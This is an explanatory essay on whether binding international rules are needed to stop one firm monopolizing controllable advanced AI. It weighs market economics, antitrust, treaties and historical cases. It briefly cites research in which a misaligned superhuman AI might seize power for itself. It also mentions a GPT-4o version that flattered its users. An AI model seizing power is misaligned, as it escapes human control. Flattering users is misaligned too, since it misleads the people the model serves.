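# International rules against a single firm monopolizing controllable advanced AI

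## What a monopoly on controllable AI would be, and what an international rule could address

A handful of private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company would have a monopoly on controllable AI if it became the only supplier of such models and the models reliably followed instructions from the company or its authorized customers. Neither condition holds today. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about how likely it is. They also disagree about whether states should agree on binding international rules or rely on competition and on antitrust law, the national and regional law against monopolization, cartels and harmful mergers.

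As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini, from its DeepMind division). Early in the year, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib named the same three in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), with "maybe" a fourth in Elon Musk's xAI. They put the models of "fast followers", including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in China, about six months behind the best.

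The leaders mostly sell hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer keeps the model and can cut them off. The fast followers on Goldstein and Salib's list have mostly released open-weight models. These developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without the developer's help or permission.

### If AI does what its owner wants

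Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Researchers call a system "aligned", in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes alignment as unsolved and quotes an industry admission that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Controllable AI is therefore an assumption, but a useful one, because it isolates a problem that better engineering would not solve.

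Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, imagine an AI superior to people at virtually every cognitive task and powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take power for itself if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, it will pursue the goals of whoever commands it, and those people may be thoughtless or malicious. A would-be dictator needs a system that follows orders, so successful alignment makes a deliberate seizure of power possible. They think the severity of this tradeoff between misalignment and misuse depends on the alignment technique and the setting, and that some techniques need not make misuse easier. They also point out that giving several people access to the system is no simple solution, since any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

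Their premise goes far beyond what a commercial monopoly requires. A company can be the only seller of a very useful tool without being able to overpower a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

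It also matters who counts as the owner. A ministry that rents a controllable model can command it only within limits the developer has set, and only while the developer keeps the service running. Final control belongs to the company that holds the weights and to any government that can give that company orders.

### Market power and how to measure it

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or refuse customers without losing business to rivals. Antitrust cases mostly depend on evidence from the existing market, such as whether prices rose after a merger. Economists can also forecast market power from the structure of an industry. Anyone who wants a rule in place before an AI monopoly exists has to rely on such forecasts.

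The forecast in dispute is that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition is that, however two firms might split the output,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and that serving each customer costs $10 a year. One firm could serve 100 million customers for a year for $2 billion. Two firms with 50 million customers each would spend $1.5 billion apiece, or $3 billion together, because each has to train its own model. The second firm also has a reason to stay out. If it enters with an identical product and the two compete on price, they will undercut each other until the price falls to $10, and neither will recover the cost of training its model.

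A market can pass this test and still support several firms. With a billion customers, one firm would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion. The inequality still holds, but duplication now adds only 9 percent to the total cost, and a rival with a slightly better product could easily cover its costs. This is why Goldstein and Salib compare training costs with the size of the market and give little weight to the absolute sum. Capacity also matters. In their example, one factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, but once demand outgrows it, a newcomer may be able to build the second factory more cheaply than the owner of the first.

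Network effects are another route to a single supplier. They arise when each additional user makes a product more valuable to the others, as on Facebook. The argument for AI is that more users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib disagree, largely because they think followers can catch up cheaply and user data now matters less to progress. These are empirical questions, and the answers could change within a few years.

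Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percentage points. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000. According to the United States Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, American agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In such a market, they presume that any merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400, so the presumption would apply.

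The lowest possible concentration score is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so a market with five or fewer suppliers always counts as highly concentrated, however fiercely they compete. The score also depends on how the market is defined. For AI, it will be high if only the three or four frontier developers are counted, and may be much lower if open-weight models a few months behind are included. A worldwide score doesn't describe each country's position. A government that can buy from only one company faces a monopoly, even if customers elsewhere can choose from four.

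### Three harms

Discussions of AI monopoly tend to combine several complaints. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", for example. It helps to separate high prices, denial of access and private political power, because they affect different people and fixing one can leave the others in place.

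The textbook harm of monopoly is high prices. Suppose the invented company is now a monopolist, and demand falls in a straight line from 100 million customers at $10 a year to none at $90. Its most profitable price is $50. At that price it serves 50 million customers, earns $40 on each after the cost of supplying them, and has $1 billion left after paying for training. The other 50 million go without, although they value the service at more than the $10 it would cost to supply them. If a regulator capped the price at about $22, roughly enough to cover the training bill, the company would serve 85 million customers.

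*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of a whole economy, where a monopolist restricts output, slows the spread of AI and keeps part of the gains as profit. In the model, the problem reduces to the competitive case if the government either pegs the price at the competitive level or taxes away all the monopoly profit. But the model has a single government acting for everyone. In a world of many states, the state that taxes the profits keeps the revenue, and foreign customers who paid the high price may receive none of it.

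Monopolists can also do damage in the markets they supply. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that sells computing power to AI developers while favouring its own models over theirs.

A monopolist could also do harm by denying access, since a fair price doesn't help a customer it refuses to serve. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that developing nations largely lack frontier AI and depend on technology from the United States or China, and that anxiety about access has spread to middle powers. Some people openly propose denying access as a policy tool. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a coalition of democracies share the supply chain for building AI and deny it to countries outside the coalition, though he hopes the whole world would eventually join.

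A country can lose access to advanced AI even without a monopoly. If three rival companies all answer to one government, a single order from that government can stop all three from selling to a foreign country. Competition among American developers would keep prices down in Nairobi or Jakarta, but it would not prevent the US government from stopping sales there.

Private political power is the hardest of the three to measure. The worry is that a company could become strong enough to steer the governments that should supervise it, or to do without them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei includes AI companies, his own industry, among the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. They have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. He thinks they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure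 of a state, and that much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build. He ranks companies below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. As a chief executive in the industry, he has an obvious interest in ranking companies last, but including them at all runs against that interest. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is adequate for this risk.

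A company could have this sort of power even if it charged nothing and turned no one away. A free model that everyone consults would give its owner more influence than an expensive one that few can afford. So a rule on prices would not limit this power, and a rule requiring the company to serve every country might increase it.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A binding rule is an obligation under international law that a state has accepted and can be held to, unlike a declaration or a voluntary code. Such rules usually come from treaties, which bind states. If a group of countries wanted a dominant AI company to sell to all of them on fair terms, they would promise one another that companies under their authority would do so. Each would then write the promise into its own law, which its regulators and courts would apply to the company. If the company broke the rule and its government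 did nothing, the other members would have a complaint under the treaty against the government, but usually not against the company.

International bodies keep to this division even in non-binding documents. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024. The resolution calls on member states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to avoid AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only "encourages" private companies to comply with the law. In a later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". He writes that private companies decide what to build and when to release it, but that states still have formidable powers over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves.

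States do not hold those powers equally. The home state, the country whose law governs the company and where its main operations lie, can inspect the company's offices, change its licence conditions or order it to serve a customer. If the home state stays out of a treaty, the members can do little more than regulate what the company does in their own territory. Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it chooses. It also thinks China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights and training processes. It expects a durable system to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

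But the home state's reluctance depends on the harm. High prices hurt its own citizens as well as foreigners, so its antitrust authority has a reason to act, and foreigners may benefit as a side effect. A company that threatens to dominate politics threatens the home government first, which gives that government a strong motive to intervene unless the company has already captured it. Amodei notes that such capture has happened before, and the East India Company is one of his examples. Denial of access can hurt only foreigners, and the home state may have ordered it. National law is least likely to help there, so an international rule would add the most, but the home state also has the least reason to sign it.

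Other countries have some bargaining power over the United States because they help supply advanced chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition whose members would ban frontier training outside a joint project, with each government enforcing the ban on its own companies. The proposal lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the chip supply, and suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States. It still gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, on the grounds that the country would not otherwise join.

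### Four positions

Goldstein and Salib argue that competition makes new rules unnecessary, and they suggest that even if AI companies did gain market power, the best remedy might be "nothing, at least for now". Others, including the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, see monopoly as a real danger and want national governments to address it through antitrust law and measures such as price regulation or publicly funded competitors. Supporters of binding international duties answer that no national authority can be relied on to protect foreigners from its own country's leading company. They therefore want states to commit by treaty to impose obligations on any dominant AI firm, such as a legal duty to supply others on fair and non-discriminatory terms (mandated access). Forethought goes further and proposes that several governments jointly own and oversee the project that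 builds the most advanced AI, so that no single country controls it.

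## The case that competition makes new rules unnecessary

In their essay, Goldstein and Salib oppose proposals for domestic regulation and do not discuss treaties, but their argument easily extends to treaties. If several companies keep competing to sell frontier AI, a treaty requiring a monopolist to sell on fair terms would apply to no one. It could also do harm by fixing rules for an industry that is still changing quickly.

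Opponents of new rules begin with the market as it stood in early 2026. Over the previous two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had each plausibly had the world's best model at some point. Prices had fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but only $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that succeeded it in August 2025. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also overtaken Google, the obvious favourite in 2017. By then Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and data centres.

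The International Center for Law & Economics reaches the same conclusion in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, which says that after several years of regulatory investigations, lasting market power and provable harm to competition "remain elusive". But a competitive market can still become a monopoly, and Vipra and Korinek, among others, expect this one to. Goldstein and Salib therefore need reasons to think competition will last.

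### Why several companies could survive

Goldstein and Salib use OpenAI as an example to compare training costs with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and some people estimate that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Answering users' requests costs OpenAI perhaps $5 billion, and the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

A rough calculation shows why the comparison matters. Treat those figures as the whole market, and suppose that a rival wins a share s of it at the same prices. In billions of dollars, the rival earns 13s, spends 5s on serving its customers and pays 1 for training. It breaks even when

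13s = 5s + 1, so s = 1/8.

A market like that has room for up to eight companies, although prices would probably fall before the eighth arrived.

The answer changes if fixed costs include more than the training run. A frontier company also pays for researchers, failed experiments and work on its next model, however many customers it has. If these raise its fixed costs to $5 billion, the break-even share rises to five-eighths of the market, which leaves room for only one company. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose a lot of money, but they attribute the losses mostly to heavy spending on research and growth, and less to old investments failing to pay off. That may be right, but a company can't treat this spending as optional if it has to keep spending at this rate to stay at the frontier.

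The best part of Goldstein and Salib's case is that staying slightly behind the leading developer is much cheaper than leading. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, the world's best model in 2023. Critics objected that the figure excluded the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the work.

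Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect more of this. First, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimate that improvements in technique halve the cost of training a model to a given standard every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match after two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a world in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months, so that the first railway's monopoly would not have lasted long. Second, performance rises very slowly with computing power. If it grew with the tenth root, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79 percent of its performance.

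How well competition from followers protects customers depends on what they use AI for. A school can manage with last year's model, but a defence ministry may not be able to if an attacker has this year's. For that ministry, the leader could be a monopolist even if followers are only months behind.

Still, fast followers can protect against denial of access as well as high prices. If it had the chips, a government that lost access to a hosted model could switch to an open-weight one without any treaty and would fall only some months behind. This protection depends on how closely the followers keep up, and determining that for late 2026 requires market data.

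Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a company can turn its lead in users into a permanent lead in quality. Unlike Facebook's members, chatbot users don't connect with one another. They do supply data, but each further batch helps less and can even make the model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that too much training on users' preferences degrades a model.

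More importantly, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems. For example, engineers have it attempt a mathematics question with a known answer many times. When an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the weights to make similar reasoning more likely. Developers need good problems and reliable ways to check answers, and they can produce both without many customers. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. A model might learn an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. But they suspect the company would have to pay that person, in which case having many customers might help little.

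Finally, the products differ. One customer may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. If enough customers have such preferences, no single company can satisfy them all, even one that could serve them more cheaply.

### Why some market power might be useful

Suppose these arguments fail and a few companies do gain market power. Goldstein and Salib would still hesitate to regulate them, for a reason they draw from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's model of growth, a company invests in research because a better product will earn it monopoly profits until someone else's better product replaces it. In simplified form, the value of an innovation is

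V = π / (r + λ),

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and λ is the average number of times a year that a rival would displace the leader. Take a lead that brings in $2 billion a year, with interest at 10 percent. If leads last five years on average, λ is 0.2 and the lead is worth about $6.7 billion. If they last six months, λ is 2 and the lead is worth about $950 million, which would not cover a $1 billion training run.

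Competition can be so fierce that companies earn too little to fund innovation, but a company with no rivals has less reason to replace a product that already sells. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be close to the best point between these extremes. About four companies earn high profits at the frontier for a few months, then followers compete those profits away, and the leaders have to innovate again.

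Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to treating AI companies like electricity utilities, with one approved supplier and a regulator that controls price and quality. To set a quality standard, the regulator would have to know which kinds of AI are worth building, and even leading researchers disagree about that. Many companies have to make large investments to find out, and most of those investments will fail. Goldstein and Salib object less to publicly funded competitors, which they expect mainly to displace private investment, and they would support a state laboratory with a specific goal that the market neglects.

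The point about ignorance is stronger against a treaty that set prices or technical standards, since many governments would have to agree to amend it. It is much weaker against a simple duty not to cut off foreign customers, because writing that rule doesn't require predicting the future of AI research.

### The 2045 scenario

To show what a competitive AI economy might look like, Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future. World output today is about $110 trillion a year. They suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent, a rate that South Korea and China have reached in recent decades, and that output is $672 trillion by 2045. (They describe this as 20 years of growth, but the figure corresponds to 19. Twenty would give $740 trillion.)

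By then the four leading AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, roughly what American grocery stores earn, so each makes $100 billion in annual profit. Apple and Google earn about that much now, but it would be a modest sum in an economy six times as large. Most of the gain from AI would go to people other than the companies' shareholders, and wealth inequality might fall.

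Nearly everything here depends on the 1 percent. At a margin of 30 percent, each company would make $3 trillion and the four together $12 trillion, more than a tenth of what the whole world produces today. The growth rate matters much less, because the companies' share of world output is simply the part of the economy they have automated multiplied by their margin:

- at 1 percent, 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.06 percent of world output;
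- at 30 percent, 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8 percent.

If the world economy grew at 3 percent a year, output in 2045 would be about $193 trillion and every company would be smaller, but these two shares would stay the same.

A 30 percent margin is plausible for a technology company with rivals. By Goldstein and Salib's own figures, Google makes around $100 billion a year on revenue of a little over $400 billion, a margin of about 25 percent. Their other arguments are also hard to reconcile with a 1 percent margin. Customers who strongly prefer Claude will pay more for it, so the differences that let several companies survive also let them charge higher markups than grocers do. And if prices barely exceed the cost of running the models, the $100 billion has to pay for training as well. If training a frontier model cost more than that in 2045, some of the four companies would have to leave the market,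 and the survivors would gain market power.

Goldstein and Salib present the scenario as plausible and surprising, but do not claim it is the most likely outcome. Their case against monopoly can hold even if the scenario does not occur. Four companies could compete hard enough to prevent a monopoly and still keep 30 percent. Competition would then protect customers from a single supplier but spread the gains less widely than the scenario suggests.

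### Chips, cloud services and political power

The essay covers only the market for general-purpose models, not chips, chipmaking machines, or cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this excludes the effects of vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain. They think these effects are real but hard to predict. For instance, when Google started making its own AI chips, it became more integrated but also gave Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, a new competitor.

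The omission affects their scenario, in which the four AI companies have margins of 1 percent and spend $39.6 trillion a year, much of it on energy and computing. If suppliers with market power kept a tenth of that spending as profit, they would make about $4 trillion, ten times the AI companies' combined profit. Goldstein and Salib see the danger. They agree that the markets of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, look more concentrated than the market for models, but take no position on whether that will last.

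Barnett (2026) argues that there is little basis for antitrust action yet, because large integrated platforms compete with one another across the whole supply chain and with specialists at particular stages. The LPE Project is more worried, and considers TSMC's position a political and national security concern as well as an economic one. The chip market may matter more than the model market to a country that hopes to fall back on an open-weight model.

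Companies with thin profits could still have considerable political power. Goldstein and Salib say that the companies in their scenario would be "immensely powerful" despite their margins, but they don't explore how. Each would take in about 1.5 percent of world output, roughly two and a half times Walmart's share today. A hundred billion dollars a year would pay for far more lobbying than any industry now buys. A company that does a noticeable part of a country's work also has influence over its government, whatever its profits, because stopping that work would be so disruptive.

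Competition weakens the influence a company gains by threatening to withdraw its service. An AI company would struggle to threaten a ministry that could move its work to a rival within a week. If moving took two years, the threat would be serious even if competition kept the company's profit margins thin. Competition offers less protection against influence over public opinion, or against rival companies that all want the same law.

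Goldstein and Salib still favour regulating serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and giving the public more control over company decisions that endanger society. But they argue that rules against monopoly are the wrong tool for these problems.

### The American objection to global governance

The United States government rejects international control of AI in principle, whatever happens to the market. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the fullest account of its reasons. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit in New Delhi that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that joining international efforts would be either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He argued that bureaucracy and central control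 would slow AI adoption, and that centralization in the name of safety makes tyrannical use of AI more likely. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out.

The argument about tyranny is a serious objection to a world body that controls the most advanced AI. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that obliges companies to serve foreign customers, because that would leave the technology in private hands. The argument about established companies also applies only to some rules. Costly safety rules can burden small firms more than large ones, but a duty that applied only to a dominant company would not burden its challengers.

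American officials have taken the same position at the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel only reviews evidence, but the American representative called it and a related dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the organization should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

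The opposition was larger in November, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Some of the governments that objected were not endorsing the American position. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the European Union complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

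Kratsios proposes what he calls AI sovereignty instead of global rules. Countries would buy the best available technology, mostly American, and run it on domestic infrastructure while their companies develop alternatives. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American suppliers. In June 2026 the State Department gathered support for a similar approach. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 35 economies that signed its statement on AI opportunity, and notes that critics call the initiative non-binding and centred on the United States. In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, Brookings also sees some American openness to voluntary commitments.

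The United States has an interest in this arrangement. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes a July 2025 executive order that promotes exports of American AI to preserve the country's technological dominance. That doesn't make Kratsios's reasons wrong, but his speech contains an example of what worries foreign buyers. He took credit for the repeal of the previous administration's "diffusion framework", which had restricted AI exports and, as he put it, placed countries such as India in a second tier. A later administration could bring back those limits, and owning a data centre would not guarantee India new chips or the next model.

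President Donald Trump has repeated the objection since. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. At an Asia-Pacific summit in November he said that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He wants the United States to do that managing, and said in the September speech that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, which is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

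## The case for leaving the problem to national antitrust law

Some people who fear an AI monopoly would fight it with domestic law. A company's home country can inspect it, sue it, split it up or control its prices without other governments' agreement. Because the leading developers are American, this means relying on Congress and American regulators and courts.

Supporters of relying on national law want more than antitrust lawsuits. Authorities usually sue after a company has broken the law, which may be too late for AI. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes that the government shape the industry in advance, using a broader set of tools that the paper calls "antimonopoly".

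### Why Narechania and Sitaraman fear concentration

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application calls a model, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Many companies sell applications, but they all depend on a few suppliers in the other three layers. In 2023 Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Even the lower figure implies a concentration index above 6,400. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

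The argument that AI is a natural monopoly comes from Narechania's earlier article, *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly* (2022). He argued that some machine-learning products may be natural monopolies because they cost a lot to develop and benefit from feedback between users and data.

The strength of this feedback depends on how much extra data helps. Suppose each doubling of data improves a product by the same amount. A company with 55 percent of users is then only about 0.3 doublings ahead of a rival with 45 percent, and the rival could probably close that gap with better engineering. A company with 90 percent is more than three doublings ahead of one with 10 percent. So the feedback may do more to protect an established monopoly than to create one.

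Narechania and Sitaraman think a small group of suppliers can do much of the same damage as a single one, so their 2024 article doesn't depend on this argument. A cloud company that also builds models can favour its own models, and a failure at one chipmaker can disrupt a whole economy. They also doubt that open-weight models solve the problem, since anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider.

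They also reject the objection that AI is changing too fast to regulate, arguing that although products change quickly, the basic organization of the supply chain is fairly stable. This argument is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models, where four companies have plausibly held the lead within a few years.

Narechania and Sitaraman consider antitrust lawsuits a poor fit for this industry. A case can take years and deals with one company's conduct at a time, and American courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past 40 years. Meanwhile, the companies can turn their wealth into political influence, which makes later regulation less likely. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust enforcement but not rely on it.

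### Their remedies

Most of the remedies Narechania and Sitaraman propose come from the law that governs railways, telephone networks and electricity companies. A regulator could separate business lines, for example by forbidding a cloud company to own a model developer. It could control a supplier's prices or require the supplier to serve all customers on equal terms. It could also require products to work together, so that customers can switch more easily. They argue that such rules would encourage innovation by the many companies that build on AI models, whereas Goldstein and Salib worry about innovation by the companies that make the models.

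Another remedy is a public option, a government service that gives customers an alternative to private ones. But a public option makes less sense if AI is a natural monopoly. The invented company described earlier just covered its costs with 85 million customers at $22 a year. If a public supplier trains its own model, charges the same price and wins half the customers, each supplier has $510 million left after serving its customers, which doesn't cover its $1 billion training bill. Taxpayers then have to cover the public supplier's loss, and the private company may leave the market. A government might accept that cost to guarantee access, but if AI is a natural monopoly, regulating one supplier is cheaper than paying for a second.

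These remedies would help foreigners to different degrees. If the United States separated cloud computing from model development, customers everywhere would deal with the separated companies. But an American price cap need not apply to exports, and Congress could reserve a public model for Americans.

All of them also depend on a home state that wants to act. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted at least five frontier developers. He may be right about the market, but a foreign government that disagrees can't make American agencies bring a case.

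### Neutrality rules for model providers

A more limited proposal would regulate how developers treat their customers, without breaking up the developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a commentary for Brookings, point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to companies they compete with. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that used Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to keep selling to a company that was joining a rival.

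Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A provider could not cut off or slow down a customer for competing with it, or use that customer's data to copy the customer's product. They compare these rules to the duties that American law placed on railways and later on telegraph and telephone companies.

The word "unjust" would be hard to apply. A developer may refuse a customer because it is short of computing power or suspects misuse, and a regulator would have to tell these reasons from excuses. Windsurf's case shows that a supplier can harm a customer without being a monopolist, since Windsurf could still turn to other developers' models.

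A country that feared losing access would want something close to this neutrality rule, but the rule is designed for software companies that compete with their supplier. A foreign health ministry doesn't compete with Anthropic, so it would need a broader rule against arbitrary refusal. Even that rule would not help if the American government had ordered the refusal.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil is the best-known case of a government breaking up a dominant company. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in Ohio in 1870, when its main product was kerosene for lamps. The company refined oil efficiently and found uses for the by-products, but it also used its size to get secret discounts from railways.

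In 1872 Rockefeller joined the South Improvement Company, a scheme under which railways would raise their rates, refund part of the money to member refiners, and also pay them when their competitors shipped oil. If the published rate was $2 a barrel and the rebate was $1, a member would pay $1 to ship its own barrel and collect $1 for each barrel a rival shipped. Protests by oil producers ended the scheme before it took effect, but in about six weeks that year Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. It then gained most of the country's refining by buying refiners elsewhere and controlling pipelines.

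| Year | Approximate share of American refining | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 10 percent or less | Rockefeller and his partners found the company |
| 1880 | 90 percent | Standard has bought out most of its rivals |
| 1906 | 70 percent | The federal government sues |
| 1911 | 64 percent | The Supreme Court orders the break-up |

Ohio acted against Standard Oil before the federal government did. In 1892 its supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners controlled their companies in many states. The partners eventually regrouped the companies under a parent in New Jersey, where the law let one corporation own others. Ohio had no power over that arrangement. The federal government could challenge it under the Sherman Act of 1890 but did not sue until 1906, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave its final ruling in May 1911, after Standard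 had dominated the industry for about 30 years.

Standard Oil's market share had already fallen by a quarter or more, to 64 percent, before the court broke it up. Producers had found large new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere, and companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around them. Kerosene had also become much cheaper during Standard's dominance. Someone who trusts competition can argue that the market was solving the problem without the court. But 64 percent is still a dominant share, and a country that needed AI could not comfortably wait 30 years for a rival to appear.

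The ruling split Standard into more than 30 companies, many of them regional. The parent gave its shareholders a proportional stake in each one, so Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent, then owned about a quarter of each. Share prices rose and he became richer. Because the companies had the same owners and separate territories, they competed little at first, but they became rivals over the following decades.

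The break-up of Standard Oil may have sped up innovation. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had developed a way to get much more petrol from each barrel of crude oil, but Standard's headquarters in New York had refused to pay for the equipment. After the break-up, the Indiana company went ahead and licensed the process to others. This is one example, but it fits the argument that a company with few rivals has less reason to replace a product that already sells.

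The ruling did much less for buyers abroad. Standard Oil of New Jersey kept its German subsidiary, the Deutsch-Amerikanische Petroleum-Gesellschaft, which sold most of Germany's lamp oil. In 1912, the year after the break-up, the German government proposed a law to put the wholesale lamp oil trade under a state-controlled monopoly. It would have bought oil from places such as Romania, Austrian Galicia and Russia, and from independent American producers. Critics doubted that these suppliers could replace Standard. The Reichstag had not passed the law when war broke out in 1914, and the plan lapsed.

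Germany could take over the sale of oil within its borders, but it could not create a supply. Competition from Russian oil and from Royal Dutch Shell helped European buyers more than the American court did. A country that wanted to replace a dominant AI company would face the same problem, unless it could run a good enough open-weight model on its own chips.

### The 1956 AT&T decree

A government can also make a monopolist share its technology without breaking it up. AT&T's Bell System ran most American telephone services and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting out other manufacturers. Under the 1956 consent decree that settled the case, Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those on the transistor, which its researchers had invented.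 Bell also had to stay out of most other industries.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of the free licences by counting later patents that cited Bell's, since inventors who build on earlier work usually cite it in their patents. They compared these counts with citations to similar patents owned by other companies, because patenting might have increased after 1956 anyway. For example, if both groups attract 100 citations before the decree, and afterwards Bell's attract 117 while the others stay at 100, the decree probably caused the difference.

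An earlier version of a study by Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation building on Bell's patents rose 17 percent after Bell had to license them for free, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. The published version (2020), which matched each Bell patent exactly with others, found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. This is probably because Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment, so a small company could use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell the equipment to. Bell could not block companies in this way in other industries.

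Citations are an imperfect measure, since some patents are far more valuable than others. Still, the result suggests that forcing a dominant company to share its technology works best where that company doesn't control the next stage of the business. A duty to license AI models might achieve little for companies that also had to rent computing power from the developer or its partners. Patents are also public, whereas closed developers keep their model weights secret. Sharing a model fully would require the developer to hand over the weights, which nobody could take back if the recipient misused them.

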